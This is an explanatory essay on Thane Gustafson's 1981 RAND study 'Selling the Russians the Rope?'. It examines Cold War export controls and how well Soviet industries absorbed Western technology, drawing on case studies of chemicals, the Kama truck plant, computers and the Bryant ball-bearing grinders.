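# Thane Gustafson's "Selling the Russians the Rope?": export controls and the capacity to absorb technology

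## What question about exports to the Soviet Union did the report set out to answer?

In April 1981 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published Thane Gustafson's *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of whether the United States could slow Soviet technological progress by restricting its exports. The subject was technology transfer, the movement of equipment, designs or know-how from one country to another, whether by trade, training, publication or theft. Gustafson concluded that the answer depended on the industry. Most Soviet imports of Western technology went to industries that lagged behind the West. There, the Soviet economic system limited what engineers and managers could learn, and the effects of these internal obstacles would "dwarf those of the most stringent embargo the Western powers might devise." Gustafson saw a clear case for export controls in sectors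 where Soviet skills were already high, above all military ones, because people there learned quickly from foreign technology.

The claim about the lagging industries held only so long as Soviet policies for innovation stayed as ineffective as they were in 1981. It also depended on what counts as a successful transfer, since a country can buy a modern factory and run it for years without learning much. Gustafson thought the most important question in the long run was whether the receiver could make imported technology work, spread it beyond one or two showcase sites, and build further advances on it. Absorption here means all three. Diffusion is the second of these, the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of an industry.

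Gustafson is a political scientist and a former RAND analyst. Georgetown University's page *Thane Gustafson* lists him as a professor of Russian and Soviet politics and energy, and credits him with seven books on Russian affairs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, paid for the 1981 study as part of a RAND project on the unanticipated effects of technology transfer.

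The title plays on a saying usually credited to Lenin, that the capitalists will sell the rope with which the communists will hang them. Nobody has shown that Lenin said it. Garson O'Toole of the website Quote Investigator reported in *The Capitalists will sell us the rope with which we will hang them* (2018) that the earliest close match dated from 1955, when a California periodical quoted an American major, George Racey Jordan, who attributed a version to Lenin. Check Your Fact's *Did Karl Marx Say, "The Last Capitalist We Hang Shall Be The One Who Sold Us The Rope"?* (2019), which draws on the same research, also gives a looser version from 1931, in which a writer named S. Dmitrijewski described millionaires whose money "helped weave the rope" for their own hanging. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) still call the saying Lenin's "famous prediction" in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold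 War export controls.

### From embargo to trade and back

The United States began restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc early in the Cold War. In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to deny the bloc military and dual-use technology (that with both civilian and military applications). CoCom's members were the United States, most of the other NATO countries and Japan. Lind and Mastanduno describe it as a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty organization. Its members met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned items, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. It lasted until 1994.

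For nearly twenty years, American policy toward Eastern Europe was a virtual trade embargo. Washington began loosening it in 1969, and over the next decade Congress passed four versions of the Export Administration Act, each an uneasy compromise between protecting national security and promoting exports. Gustafson judged that, on the whole, exports took priority. RAND researchers also took part in rethinking the policy. After the American and Soviet governments signed accords on scientific and technical cooperation in 1972, Charles Wolf (1974) considered whether the controls should become less rigid and what the United States should ask for in return, in *U.S. Technology Exchange with the Soviet Union*.

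The Export Administration Act of 1979 was in force when Gustafson wrote. Congress began its findings by stating that Americans' ability to trade abroad was a fundamental concern of policy. It also required the government to review any export that would make a "significant contribution" to the military potential of a hostile country. Gustafson pointed out that even feed grain qualifies if "significant contribution" is defined broadly enough.

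In practice, officials at the Commerce and Defense Departments kept a list of items with possible military uses and judged, one license application at a time, how likely the buyer was to divert the item to the military. One dispute shows how difficult these judgments could be. Sperry Univac had sold an American computer to a Soviet design agency in the synthetic-rubber industry, and critics worried that engineers at the nearby Tupolev aircraft plant might use it to calculate stresses in wings. Gustafson replied that synthetic rubber has military importance too, and that an eight-year-old computer design would probably make more difference in the rubber industry than at Tupolev, a top-priority plant that presumably already had good computers.

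On January 4, 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter announced in an *Address to the Nation* that the government would license no exports of high technology or other strategic items to the Soviet Union until further notice, while it revised its licensing policy. In a letter to Congress, he reported that the Secretary of Commerce had refused eight high-technology applications on January 11. Gustafson saw the suspension as more than a response to the invasion, because dissatisfaction with the export-control system had been building in Washington for several years and officials already had a replacement in mind.

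### The Bucy report and its list

The replacement came from a Pentagon advisory panel under J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive. Its findings, published as the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), are usually called the Bucy report. George Heilmeier, then director of DARPA, sat on the panel, so the agency that later paid for Gustafson's study had contributed to the ideas he examined.

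Bucy's panel wanted the government to control exports of know-how instead of products. Its subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and all four concluded that a country gains much more capability from mastering design and manufacture than from owning the finished product. The panel thought engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart.

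It followed that officials should watch "active" transfers, in which the seller teaches the buyer. The panel ranked seventeen channels by how well they conveyed technology. Turnkey plants, which a foreign supplier designs, equips and hands over ready to run, ranked at the top, near joint ventures and licenses with extensive teaching. Sales of products without maintenance data ranked near the bottom, and trade exhibits came last.

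The panel wanted to protect lead time, the number of years by which one country is ahead of another in a technology. It accepted that know-how eventually spreads, so it advised refusing exports that would give the receiver a revolutionary advance, but allowing many that would only add a little to the progress it was already making.

Bucy and his colleagues expected a smaller system to result. They complained that the existing control list was too long, and they wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly so they could concentrate on the few dangerous ones. But in October 1980 the Pentagon produced an Initial List of Militarily Critical Technologies that included videodisk recording, polymeric materials and dozens of other entries just as broad. Gustafson remarked that the entire Commerce Department would have been too small to administer it. The list was only advisory, but Lind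 and Mastanduno, reviewing the whole CoCom period, also find that the emphasis on know-how widened American controls. Civilian and military production use the same know-how, so it is harder to separate civilian from military skills than civilian from military goods.

But Gustafson objected mainly to the reasoning behind the list. Its compilers had listed techniques that could harm the United States in Soviet hands, without explaining how or why a technique moves from one country to another. They assumed that a country acquires advanced technology by being exposed to it, as a person catches a virulent disease.

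The Bucy panel had been more careful. It held that active transfer works when the receiver has a clear goal backed by resources, competent people, and an infrastructure able to supply parts and equipment. But it simply stated its belief that Russia and Eastern Europe met these conditions and were "receptive hosts." Much of Gustafson's report is in effect a reply to that assumption. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the panel meant only the technologies its subcommittees had studied. These included airframes and jet engines, which were close to the military sector, where Gustafson also expected Soviet engineers to learn fast. The assumption became much more doubtful when officials extended it to polymers.

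### What the Soviet Union might gain

Gustafson asked what export controls were meant to prevent before he asked whether they worked. He distinguished three possible effects of technology transfer: direct military gains in the near term, indirect military gains in the longer term, and faster economic growth in general.

A near-term gain could come from a revolutionary breakthrough. Gustafson's hypothetical example was Soviet physicists learning the Ulam-Teller principle, the key to an efficient hydrogen bomb, while they were still looking for their own solution. A gain could also come from an import that filled one gap in an otherwise mature program. Some critics believed this had happened after 1972, when Washington approved the sale of 168 American grinding machines suited to making the tiny ball bearings in missile guidance systems. A seller might also not recognize its product's military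 value. DuPont first developed Kevlar for radial tires, and American defense contractors discovered its value for missile casings by accident at an aerospace fair, where Soviet visitors could have noticed it first.

Even so, Gustafson put the chances of a "sudden doomsday giveaway through trade" at next to nil, for reasons that had to do with how weapons come about:

- The military balance was stable. American nuclear forces contained so much redundancy that no single new Soviet weapon could confer a meaningful advantage in the short term.
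- A major weapons system combines many technologies, which accumulate over years and often rest on basic science that both sides are studying. A new threat would be visible from a long way off.
- Soviet military research was already strong. William Perry, an undersecretary of defense, had said in 1979 that the Soviet Union might be putting five times the American effort into high-energy lasers.

Gustafson added that the most useful thing for a rival in that position to learn is often just that something can be done, and no licensing office can keep that secret. Where the West did have a clearly superior weapon, such as the Sidewinder missile, the Soviets had shown that they could get the design without trade.

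These are good reasons to doubt that a single sale would be catastrophic. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the gradual effect of many smaller sales, and the point about redundancy applies best to nuclear weapons. Gustafson also saw a more difficult issue, which was whether the West was selling the Russians not the rope but "the capacity to make it themselves."

That worry came from a change in what weapons required. The Soviet Union had a command economy, in which the state set output targets, prices and supplies by administrative order, and its leaders had long given the military a privileged claim on people, materials and political attention. The armed forces could take the best of what civilian factories made while the rest of industry lagged. This became self-defeating as new weapons came to depend on alloys, data processing, communications and automated assembly, and so on the whole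 range of an advanced industrial economy. Western technology might therefore help the Soviet Union most by modernizing the civilian industries that its planners had neglected. But a government that tries to block this kind of help has no obvious place to stop, because almost any advanced product becomes militarily relevant.

### Do imports free resources for the military?

Economic growth raised the same difficulty more generally. Foreign suppliers, not all of them Western, provided about 15 percent of the capital equipment that the Soviet Union installed between 1971 and 1975. Gustafson thought that Western technology might not add much to total Soviet growth, but that it let leaders start quickly in a branch of industry that had suddenly become important. Some Americans argued that such imports helped the military even when the goods were harmless. If a Western plant lets the Soviet Union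 make fertilizer with less labor and steel, planners can use the labor and steel they save to make weapons. If this argument, known as the displacement argument, is right, any import that raises productivity helps the military.

Gustafson doubted that imports released Soviet resources. Some Western and Soviet experts held that each ruble of imported equipment needed about five rubles of supporting investment in infrastructure and staff training before it would work. At that rate, 100 million rubles' worth of foreign machinery would tie up another 500 million rubles of Soviet resources, and an industry with high enough priority might compete with the military for them. The ratio alone does not show whether imports released resources, because a plant with Soviet machines would also have needed buildings and trained workers. The answer depends on how much more support a plant with foreign machines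 required, and Gustafson gave no figure for that.

His stronger reply concerned how Soviet leaders allocated resources. The displacement argument depends on the assumption that savings in civilian industry could and would flow to the armed forces. The little evidence available on Soviet military spending showed a steady rise through the Brezhnev years, regardless of large swings in high-technology trade. One would expect this if the leadership met the military's needs first, however it defined them, and divided the remainder among everyone else. Under such a rule, the resources saved by imports go to civilian users, so an embargo takes resources from them and leaves military spending unchanged.

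Gustafson also questioned whether the two sectors were rivals. Oil from new wells in Western Siberia supported the armed forces as well as the civilian economy, and Soviet leaders were sending imported technology mainly to industries they were also building up through domestic research.

Gustafson conceded that the military's claims severely strained the rest of the economy, and that enough strain might force the leaders to divert resources to civilian needs such as energy. That was a reason for the West not to relieve the strain. One counterargument at the time was that a backward or energy-starved Soviet Union would be more dangerous. He found no particular evidence for that either, since Soviet foreign policy had stayed much the same through good economic times and bad. He thought the debate about growth yielded no clear answers, and that controls broad enough to impede growth would probably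 be self-defeating.

Gustafson deliberately left out the political use of export controls to punish or influence Soviet conduct abroad, which had been part of the purpose of Carter's suspension. Gustafson did not necessarily object to such uses, and allowed that an embargo with little technical effect could still work as a symbolic statement. He examined only whether controls achieved their legal purpose of protecting national security and preserving military lead time.

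Gustafson suspected that the remaining benefit, an indirect, long-term military gain, might matter most. Any weapon soon becomes outdated, so a country keeps its lead by being better at producing new advances. He argued that controls on this broad middle ground would make sense only if there was evidence that an export would help the Soviets remove fundamental obstacles to their own innovation, and that the United States was uniquely able to withhold it. He looked for that evidence in the record of Soviet industries that had already imported Western technology, including chemicals, motor vehicles and computers.

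## Why did some Soviet industries learn from imported technology and others not?

Soviet factory managers earned bonuses and kept their jobs by meeting annual targets, above all for gross output. Retooling for a new process was slow and reduced output in the meantime, and the plan was too tight to make up the loss. The supply system was rigid, so new materials might not arrive. Even if the process worked, the price that officials set for the new product would rarely cover the expense and the risk. Managers who kept making the old product still had customers, because goods were scarce and buyers had nowhere else to go. Gustafson concluded that for most Soviet industries innovation was "uncertain, unprofitable and unnecessary."

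Prices gave little guidance, because officials often let a producer charge more for a new product whether or not it was more productive. Buyers had little reason to object, since the target system often rewarded them for using expensive inputs. So when a ministry ordered a factory to innovate, the factory could comply with a product that was new only in name, or with costly refinements that no user needed.

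Soviet researchers had plenty of new ideas but rarely worked with the people who could use them. The Academy of Sciences did the best basic research, while the industrial ministries ran most applied research through directorates that had no stake in what the factories achieved. An idea needed official approval each time it passed from one organization to another. It also needed a pilot plant, where engineers could turn a working model into something a factory could mass-produce. Ministries that were short of output kept commandeering these plants for routine production, which took up at least 20 percent of the capacity of those attached to research institutes, and as much as half by some counts. In one case, Japanese companies built two steel plants under Soviet license, using advances in continuous casting that the Soviet steel ministry had failed to introduce at home.

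These obstacles affected foreign ideas too. Gustafson reasoned that without good pilot plants, Soviet industry would find a foreign patent harder to use than a complete foreign factory.

Much of the evidence for this account came from Soviet newspapers and economic journals, where such complaints had been common since the 1930s. Gustafson warned that complaints about pilot plants might reflect the critical bias of the press and the self-interest of engineers more than the state of the plants. Scientists called industry indifferent, and factory executives replied that scientists brought them crude drawings and no economic justification. Neither side is a reliable judge of the other, but both described the gap between research and production on which the argument depends.

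### Two accounts of high priority

Soviet weapons designers worked in the same command economy and often did well. Western specialists agreed that high priority was crucial but disagreed about how it helped. On one account it worked by brute force, giving military projects the best people and materials and letting their sponsors override administrative obstacles. Military customers could also reject poor work, which few civilian buyers could do.

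Other specialists thought that high priority created a sheltered setting in which managers could develop better methods. These managers put research and production under one management, had design teams compete in the early stages of a project, stationed customers' representatives in the factories, and signed enforceable contracts.

Soviet leaders could not repeat the military's success across the economy if it came from brute force, since one industry gets the best engineers only if others go without. But if it came from better management, civilian industries might adopt the same methods with much less privilege, and in 1968 the leaders bet on that explanation.

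### The reforms of 1968 to 1979

A decree that year launched a series of experiments, beginning with the Ministry of Electrical Equipment. A Soviet official later told American visitors that its minister had been the only one willing to try. The ministry created a single fund for research and development out of its profits, hoping to finance projects all the way from the laboratory to the factory floor. But only 10 percent of the fund went to start-up costs in 1971, and in 1975 the share was still under 15 percent. A manager ordered to launch a new product had to charge the remaining start-up costs to the factory's own production costs, which cut its profit and its bonuses.

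The ministry also had committees rate every product every three years. The share of output in the top category rose from 12.2 percent in 1968 to 43.5 percent in 1978. This rise is hard to interpret, because the committees included customers who had good reason not to offend the ministry that supplied them.

American specialists saw major progress in the ministry's large generators, but Gustafson doubted that the reform explained much of it. The generator makers already had their own research staffs and test facilities, some competition among themselves, and a customer, the Ministry of Power, that was far more powerful than the customers on the rating committees. These advantages look similar to the military sector's management methods, so the generators lend some support to the view that management mattered.

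Another experiment combined research and production in single organizations run by scientists. Among the best known was Plastpolimer, formed in Leningrad in 1969 to develop plastics. It joined a research institute to the Okhtinsk factory, which dated from 1719 and had made gunpowder until the late 1920s. Initially, only 20 percent of the factory's output was related to the institute's research, and after ten years the share had reached only 43 percent. Plastpolimer's managers wanted to turn the factory into a pilot plant, but their superiors in the chemical industry kept demanding products such as plastic toys. In 1972 the institute usually had to test its new products at other chemical plants around the country. Plastpolimer did speed up some projects, and it designed one pilot plant in nine months. But its director complained in 1979 that output targets were turning research scientists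 into production supervisors.

By 1979 Soviet leaders were less confident. In a second decree that year, they extended the experiments to more ministries but acknowledged that innovation would not improve much unless planning and management improved as a whole. They had also made little effort to combine reform with imports. Most foreign equipment went to industries that were not attempting the best-publicized reforms, perhaps because leaders expected quicker results from a foreign factory than from a reform. Imported machinery therefore usually arrived in places where the old incentives still applied.

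### Chemicals, trucks and computers

The chemical industry imported equipment on an enormous scale but still could not advance without more imports. Soviet purchases of foreign chemical equipment rose from 218 million rubles in 1970 to 1,744 million in 1978, and the share from developed Western countries went from 38 to 76 percent. By the end of the decade, Western equipment accounted for between two-thirds and all of Soviet output of polyethylene, polypropylene, polyester fiber and acrylic fiber. The buying had begun about twenty years earlier, when Soviet industry had almost no experience with these materials. Even the industry's best work lagged behind the West's. In 1976 a joint Soviet and East German plant that made polyethylene under high pressure won a State Prize, but Western firms were soon making polyethylene more productively under low pressure.

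Gustafson suspected that the imports had held back Soviet research, and one episode fits this suspicion. Between 1956 and 1962, the institute and factory that later formed Plastpolimer set up their own low-pressure production, taking at most half the industry's usual time. Yet the Soviet Union ordered large low-pressure plants from the West German firm Salzgitter in 1962 and again in 1972.

But the dependence has other possible explanations. Soviet builders and makers of chemical equipment were weak, and the military competed for some of the same skills. Buying abroad also seemed fairly safe, because many Western suppliers wanted the business. And since Soviet leaders turned to imports partly because the industry was weak, its continued weakness does not prove that imports did harm. In Plastpolimer's case, Gustafson admitted he could not tell which explanation was right.

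The record shows that twenty years of buying foreign plants were not enough to create an independent industry. This counts against the Bucy panel's ranking of turnkey plants among the most effective ways to transfer technology. The training that came with such plants mainly taught Soviet staff how to run an established process and gave them little help in designing the next one.

In truck making, by contrast, the Soviet Union already had a strong industry when it built the Kama River plant in the 1970s. Soviet engineers designed the eight-ton truck, planned the project and built the workshops. They bought only specialized machinery and its layout plans from abroad. The American firm Pullman-Swindell designed three of the plant's four foundries, while a rotating team of 70 Soviet engineers worked in the United States to oversee the design. Soviet engineers designed the fourth foundry.

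Gustafson thought this amounted to an apprenticeship. The visitors could learn how to organize design, assembly, maintenance, costing and quality control. People pick up such skills through long, close contact, and only if they already know enough to follow.

American officials also worried about the training that came with exports. *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes the 1975 case of a computer system for the Kama foundry. A task force wanted to limit the depth of the training and the number of Soviet staff who received it. The auditors could not establish whether the final license included these limits, because the Commerce Department could not find the document.

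The imports mattered even though Soviet engineers were skilled. In a paper reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the Western equipment and technology that went into Kama at more than $1.5 billion and reported that Soviet forces in Afghanistan were using the plant's trucks. Gustafson thought the West had helped most by saving the Soviets time. The two accounts are compatible, because an army may value that time a great deal.

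Soviet computer engineers followed Western designs closely but remained behind. Their machines had been roughly level with American ones in the mid-1950s, but the industry then went through more than a decade of comparative neglect. From 1969 the Soviet Union and its East European allies developed the Ryad series, which reproduced the functions of IBM's 360 and 370 computers. Ryad machines used IBM's instruction set, so they could run IBM software with little difficulty, but their builders did not copy IBM's components or manufacturing methods in detail. Gustafson, relying on the computer specialist Seymour Goodman, considered this a real achievement, but fifteen years of effort had not closed the gap. Copying a proven design saved effort, but Western companies had moved on by the time the copy was ready.

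Gustafson blamed Soviet institutions more than Western controls. The ministries that built computers neglected service, software and add-on equipment and worked poorly with users, who were themselves slow to adapt. This helps explain why Soviet organizations got less out of their computers than they might have, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole lag. Soviet buyers had imported chemical plants on a large scale but could not do the same with computer factories, and nobody can say how much such factories would have helped. The CIA paper that the Congressional Research Service reprinted listed fabrication and production among the problems that had long limited Soviet computers, and better manufacturing equipment might have eased both.

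Gustafson drew from these cases what he called a "seemingly paradoxical theorem": the more skilled a Soviet industry already was, the more it benefited from foreign technology, and the harder it was to stop it from benefiting. The idea is plausible, since people need some knowledge of a field to learn from others in it. But three industries are too few to establish it, and they differed in more than their starting skill. The truck engineers also had a contract that gave them extensive training, and their industry had grown over decades. The chemical industry had to expand suddenly, and Gustafson thought that sudden priority combined with a flood of imports tended to discourage domestic innovation.

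### The Bryant grinders

The most famous export case of the period, the ball-bearing grinder sale that the Commerce Department approved in August 1972, does not fit the theorem neatly. The Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont made the machines, which are used to produce miniature bearings for both commercial aircraft and missile gyroscopes. Less than a year after the approval, the Soviet Union began flight-testing missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. Critics, among them Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, charged that the Soviet Union could not have put these missiles into production without the imported machines.

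According to GAO, the Commerce Department had revoked licenses for similar equipment in 1961. Four months before the 1972 approval, an interagency committee unanimously recommended refusing the sale, and the officials involved knew that the machines would probably relieve a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. The White House received the recommendation just before President Nixon's visit to Moscow and never adopted it.

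After Nixon returned, officials reopened the case, arguing that other countries sold comparable machines. A Commerce Department technician visited a Swiss bearing manufacturer, watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side, and judged them comparable. The Defense Department then dropped its objection without considering whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling theirs.

Still, the charge about the missiles was probably wrong. By 1981 the intelligence agencies' official view was that the Bryant machines had arrived too late to be crucial to that generation of missiles, and that the Soviet Union already had similar machines from other countries. It had also been making missile bearings for a long time. *Loza. Brief summary of the plant and workers settlement history*, by the Russian manufacturer OK-Loza, traces the company's plant near Moscow to a 1949 order, signed by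 Stalin, to supply bearings for rocket gyroscopes. Soviet factories finished such bearings largely by hand and rejected a high proportion of them. American manufacturers had a similar problem, rejecting about nine sets in ten by a Defense Intelligence Agency official's 1976 estimate.

The CIA paper reprinted by the Congressional Research Service presented Western technology in general as a far greater danger than Gustafson did, but its account of this point mostly matched his. A few such machines, American or foreign, would have met all the needs of Soviet missile designers. The purchases allowed large-volume production sooner than Soviet industry would probably have managed alone. Gustafson thought that civilian customers, who had been getting second-rate bearings, might have gained the most.

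Gustafson was more interested in how Soviet engineers went on to build their own high-precision machines. The Il'ich machine-tool factory in Leningrad had tried to develop them in the late 1950s and failed. When Bryant's president toured the factory in the late 1960s, he told his hosts, according to a Soviet newspaper, that they would gain nothing even if he gave them drawings of all his machines. In 1971 Soviet leaders decided that the factory should try again. By about 1974 it could show a commission from Moscow six working machines: two Bryants, two exact copies of them and two of Soviet design. It made ten more, largely by hand, in 1975 and 1976, and by 1977 it had produced 53. A second factory then joined in, and output reached 209 machines in 1978 and 234 in 1979. Soviet sources claimed that the new machines worked to closer tolerances than Western ones and made further imports unnecessary.

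If this is true, a factory with little relevant skill caught up within a decade. The main reason seems to have been its high priority. Officials brought in basic-research institutes, provided extra millions of rubles, and relieved the factory of some other production orders. The Bryant machines also helped, as models to copy and as a standard to meet. But the story comes almost entirely from Soviet newspapers, and its main source is a 1980 article called "The Logic of Victory." The production figures are specific enough to be believable, though the claim to have surpassed Western precision is harder to accept without an outside test.

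The case also bears on whether restricting exports pushes a country to develop its own technology. The first decision on the program came in 1971, at the height of détente, although the program did not enter the national five-year plan until late 1975, after trade relations with the United States had soured. Gustafson attributed the decision to growing demand for bearings and the rising cost of depending on imports, rather than to any particular event in the West. Fear that imports would be cut off may still have played some part. The same newspaper article noted that Bryant could refuse to trade for political reasons, and the United States had revoked such licenses ten years earlier.

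A Western embargo clearly stimulated Soviet work on synthetic diamonds. After Western countries stopped selling industrial diamonds to the Soviet Union, its leaders made producing them artificially a high priority. A research institute founded in 1948 took until 1960 to make the first Soviet synthetic diamonds, and mass production began only in 1965. The work continued even after prospectors found large natural deposits in Yakutia in 1954 and 1955, though these deposits may have eased the shortage before mass production began.

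## Which exports did Gustafson think worth controlling, and was he right?

If Gustafson's theorem is right, export controls are least effective against skilled industries, which gain the most from foreign technology and are also the hardest to stop from learning it. An experienced engineer can learn from a sample or a published paper, while a beginner may need years of teaching. Gustafson added the corollary that Soviet industries would get better at using foreign technology over time, unless planners held back their own innovators by relying too heavily on foreign suppliers, as he believed they had in chemicals. Controls could therefore at best delay a strong industry.

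### Three kinds of export

Gustafson worried least about finished plants and products that went to weak industries, usually as part of a crash modernization program. He expected these imports to raise output for some years without improving the industry's ability to create or spread new technology. He therefore thought officials deciding on a license should mainly ask whether the United States wanted to help the Soviet Union produce more of the goods in question, such as oil or synthetic fiber. He made an exception for exports that would remove a major bottleneck in military-related production.

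Gustafson favored controls on teaching skills to industries that already innovated well. He meant training and long joint work between engineers, as on the Kama foundries. He expected these controls to be only "a limited holding action," because such industries learned quickly and could usually find another country to teach them.

Gustafson thought it was impossible to control general ideas about management, such as how to design incentives or divide up tasks. Western books on the subject were everywhere, and Soviet specialists knew them well. They had even modeled their management courses on the Harvard Business School's case method. But the Soviet economy made the ideas hard to apply.

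Gustafson used computers to illustrate his scheme. He put most general-purpose hardware in the low-concern group, provided that the supplier modified it to prevent military use, for instance by slowing down a Univac. As with the Ryad machines, any copy would be out of date by the time it was ready. The Soviet government also wanted computers so badly that if it could not buy a common model, it would get one by other means. He classed software with the skills worth controlling, especially the part that people teach in person. He put knowledge of how to organize computer service or use computers in business among the ideas that could not be controlled. He thought this knowledge might matter most, since a computer is of little use without maintenance, training and add-on equipment.

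The example does not fit the scheme very well. The low-concern group was meant for weak industries that received sudden imports, but Soviet computer makers had steadily received high priority since 1968 and were building up their own skills. Software fits even less well. Gustafson wanted to control it as a skill taught to a strong industry, yet he also wrote that Soviet programmers had innovated less successfully than hardware engineers and depended more on the West. In practice, he seems to have sorted computer exports by whether they were machines, skills or ideas, and to have given the receiver's ability much less weight than his theorem suggests.

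### Costs and benefits at the margin

Gustafson thought controls could slow Soviet development slightly but not halt it. He therefore wanted officials to extend them only as long as each extension brought a political benefit that was easy to identify and at least as great as the political harm it added.

Gustafson did not quantify the costs or benefits of export controls, but he explained how they would change as the controls expanded. When a technology has an immediate military use, the benefit of withholding it is specific and American allies are more likely to agree. The United States is also more likely to dominate the field, so the Soviet Union cannot simply buy the technology elsewhere. When a technology helps Soviet industry in general over many years, the benefits of withholding it are more diffuse and the costs are higher. The case for controls was therefore strongest where a technology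 had an immediate military use and the United States had a clear lead over other Western countries.

The second condition excluded a great deal, because the United States sold the Soviet Union very little. American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union came to $183 million in 1979, about a tenth of what the country spent on advanced machinery from West Germany, France and Japan combined. In 1978 American companies supplied about 3 percent of the chemical equipment that the Soviet Union bought from developed Western countries, down from nearly 18 percent two years earlier. Austria and Switzerland also sold it advanced technology, and Gustafson thought they were unlikely to cooperate with tighter controls. Other suppliers could therefore usually replace American ones, but a small sale could still include a machine nobody else made, which is why the test includes the American lead in each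 technology.

The drawbacks were already visible. The Carter administration had tried economic reprisals against the French company Creusot-Loire for signing a Soviet contract that Washington disliked. In early 1980 the Commerce Department kept Soviet representatives out of two technical conferences in the United States, one on laser fusion and one on bubble memories, a way of storing computer data. Delegates from other foreign countries were asked to pledge not to tell colleagues in communist countries what they had learned. Gustafson thought such measures were especially unwise when the United States was itself starting to depend on foreign advances.

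Gustafson explicitly advised against replacing the critical-technologies approach with a "critical-receivers" approach, in which officials would assess how well each Soviet buyer could absorb a technology and license exports accordingly. He thought nobody knew enough about individual Soviet industries, or about how innovation works anywhere, to make such an approach succeed. He expected officials to go on reviewing individual exports for clear and immediate military uses. He meant his findings about absorption to inform the broader question of which direction it was safer to err in. His warning against the critical-receivers approach is easy to overlook because it appears on the last page of his report and is missing from the summary at the front.

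It also limits how useful the three groups are. An official who wants to control skills taught to strong industries has to decide which industries are strong. That may be easy for missile design or plastics, but much harder for an industry like computers, where Soviet engineers were behind but improving.

### What the Soviet papers revealed

In 1981, the year Gustafson's report came out, a KGB officer codenamed Farewell gave Western governments detailed information about how the Soviet Union acquired their technology. Much of it became public in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which described two programs. In one, the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, gathered requests from twelve industries for Western documents and sample equipment, and passed the requests to the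 intelligence services and other collectors. In the other, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought larger batches of export-controlled machinery for production lines.

Between 1976 and 1980, the commission's program fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests and brought in over 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents. Soviet organizations used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents to improve military equipment. They estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years in developing new aircraft radars.

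This is weaker evidence than it seems against a report that called the Soviet record of absorption poor, because the main beneficiaries were industries that Gustafson had expected to learn well. Two of the twelve industries, electronics and the one that made armor and electro-optical equipment, accounted for more than half of the military research projects that benefited in the early 1980s. In armor, Soviet designers were already level with the West or ahead of it, and they used Western technology to extend their lead. The chemical industry, by contrast, received the second-largest amount of hardware but came only tenth in the research costs it saved. The theorem predicts this contrast, but the test is imperfect because the savings covered only research costs and Soviet managers tended to exaggerate them. The program was also designed to serve the military, so it provides little evidence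 of how ordinary civilian factories would have used the same material.

The Pentagon's explanation for Soviet dependence was also close to Gustafson's. The Office of the Secretary of Defense blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy, and expected the dependence to continue even if the Soviet Union made major economic reforms. It described the commission as the military's main tool for getting around the Soviet economy's inefficiencies, which is roughly what high priority meant in Gustafson's account.

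The papers cast doubt on his emphasis on teaching. Most of the commission's requests for technology seem to have been for hardware alone, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that protecting products was as important as protecting know-how. Soviet engineers had copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor from samples and had even kept the American part number inside their own. Gustafson's theorem helps explain how, since skilled engineers can learn a lot from an object. But it also implies that restricting training, his main policy for strong industries, will not be enough to protect a lead over a skilled rival.

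A panel that reviewed the intelligence two years later was less worried about products. In the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), it judged that copying from samples was generally unproductive for complicated devices such as dense computer chips, because success depends more on the factory than on the chip's visible features. Losing a few units of most products would therefore have little military significance. The panel made an exception for "keystone equipment," machines that let their owner make large quantities of something else, and noted that precision ball-bearing grinders had been cited as an example. This exception usefully corrects Gustafson's scheme, where such a machine counts as a finished product and becomes a concern only if someone notices the military bottleneck.

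The panel also concluded that espionage was the most valuable channel for the Soviet military, ahead of smuggling and legal purchases. Export licensing does not stop espionage, so the Farewell papers, though good evidence of what the Soviet Union wanted, are much weaker evidence that stricter licensing would have kept it from getting what it wanted. Gustafson had made a similar point about the Sidewinder missile.

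### Chips and milling machines

Chipmaking is the most difficult case for his argument. Soviet buyers could not order whole computer factories as they did chemical plants. But in a paper that the Congressional Research Service reprinted in 1982, the CIA reported that the Soviet bloc had acquired, legally and illegally, hundreds of pieces of chipmaking equipment for every stage from preparing silicon wafers to testing finished chips. Dummy companies in the West bought some of it and shipped it through several countries to hide its destination. The CIA estimated that the equipment and know-how, if combined, could meet all of the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the whole country's needs. It also thought Soviet microelectronics could not have reached the level it had by then without them.

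The words "if combined" matter, because a country can own the equipment for a modern chip industry without being able to run one. Still, this is more than the chemical industry's experience would lead anyone to expect from imported machinery. Gustafson's exception for military bottlenecks covers the case, because the equipment went to factories that supplied the armed forces. But the exception then has to be broad, since the CIA maintained that dual-use technology almost always reached military industries first. Its example was two huge floating drydocks that the Soviet Union bought for civilian use and then sent to its Pacific and Northern fleets, where they were the only docks able to service its new aircraft carriers. If such diversions were common, officials could not safely assume that a product sold to a weak civilian industry would stay there.

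According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Defense Department, drawing on the Farewell papers, calculated that the American lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The National Academies panel, however, found that the Soviet Union was on average about five to ten years behind in most dual-use technologies and did not appear to be catching up. The panel thought that reliance on outdated Western equipment might even have widened the gap, particularly in computing.

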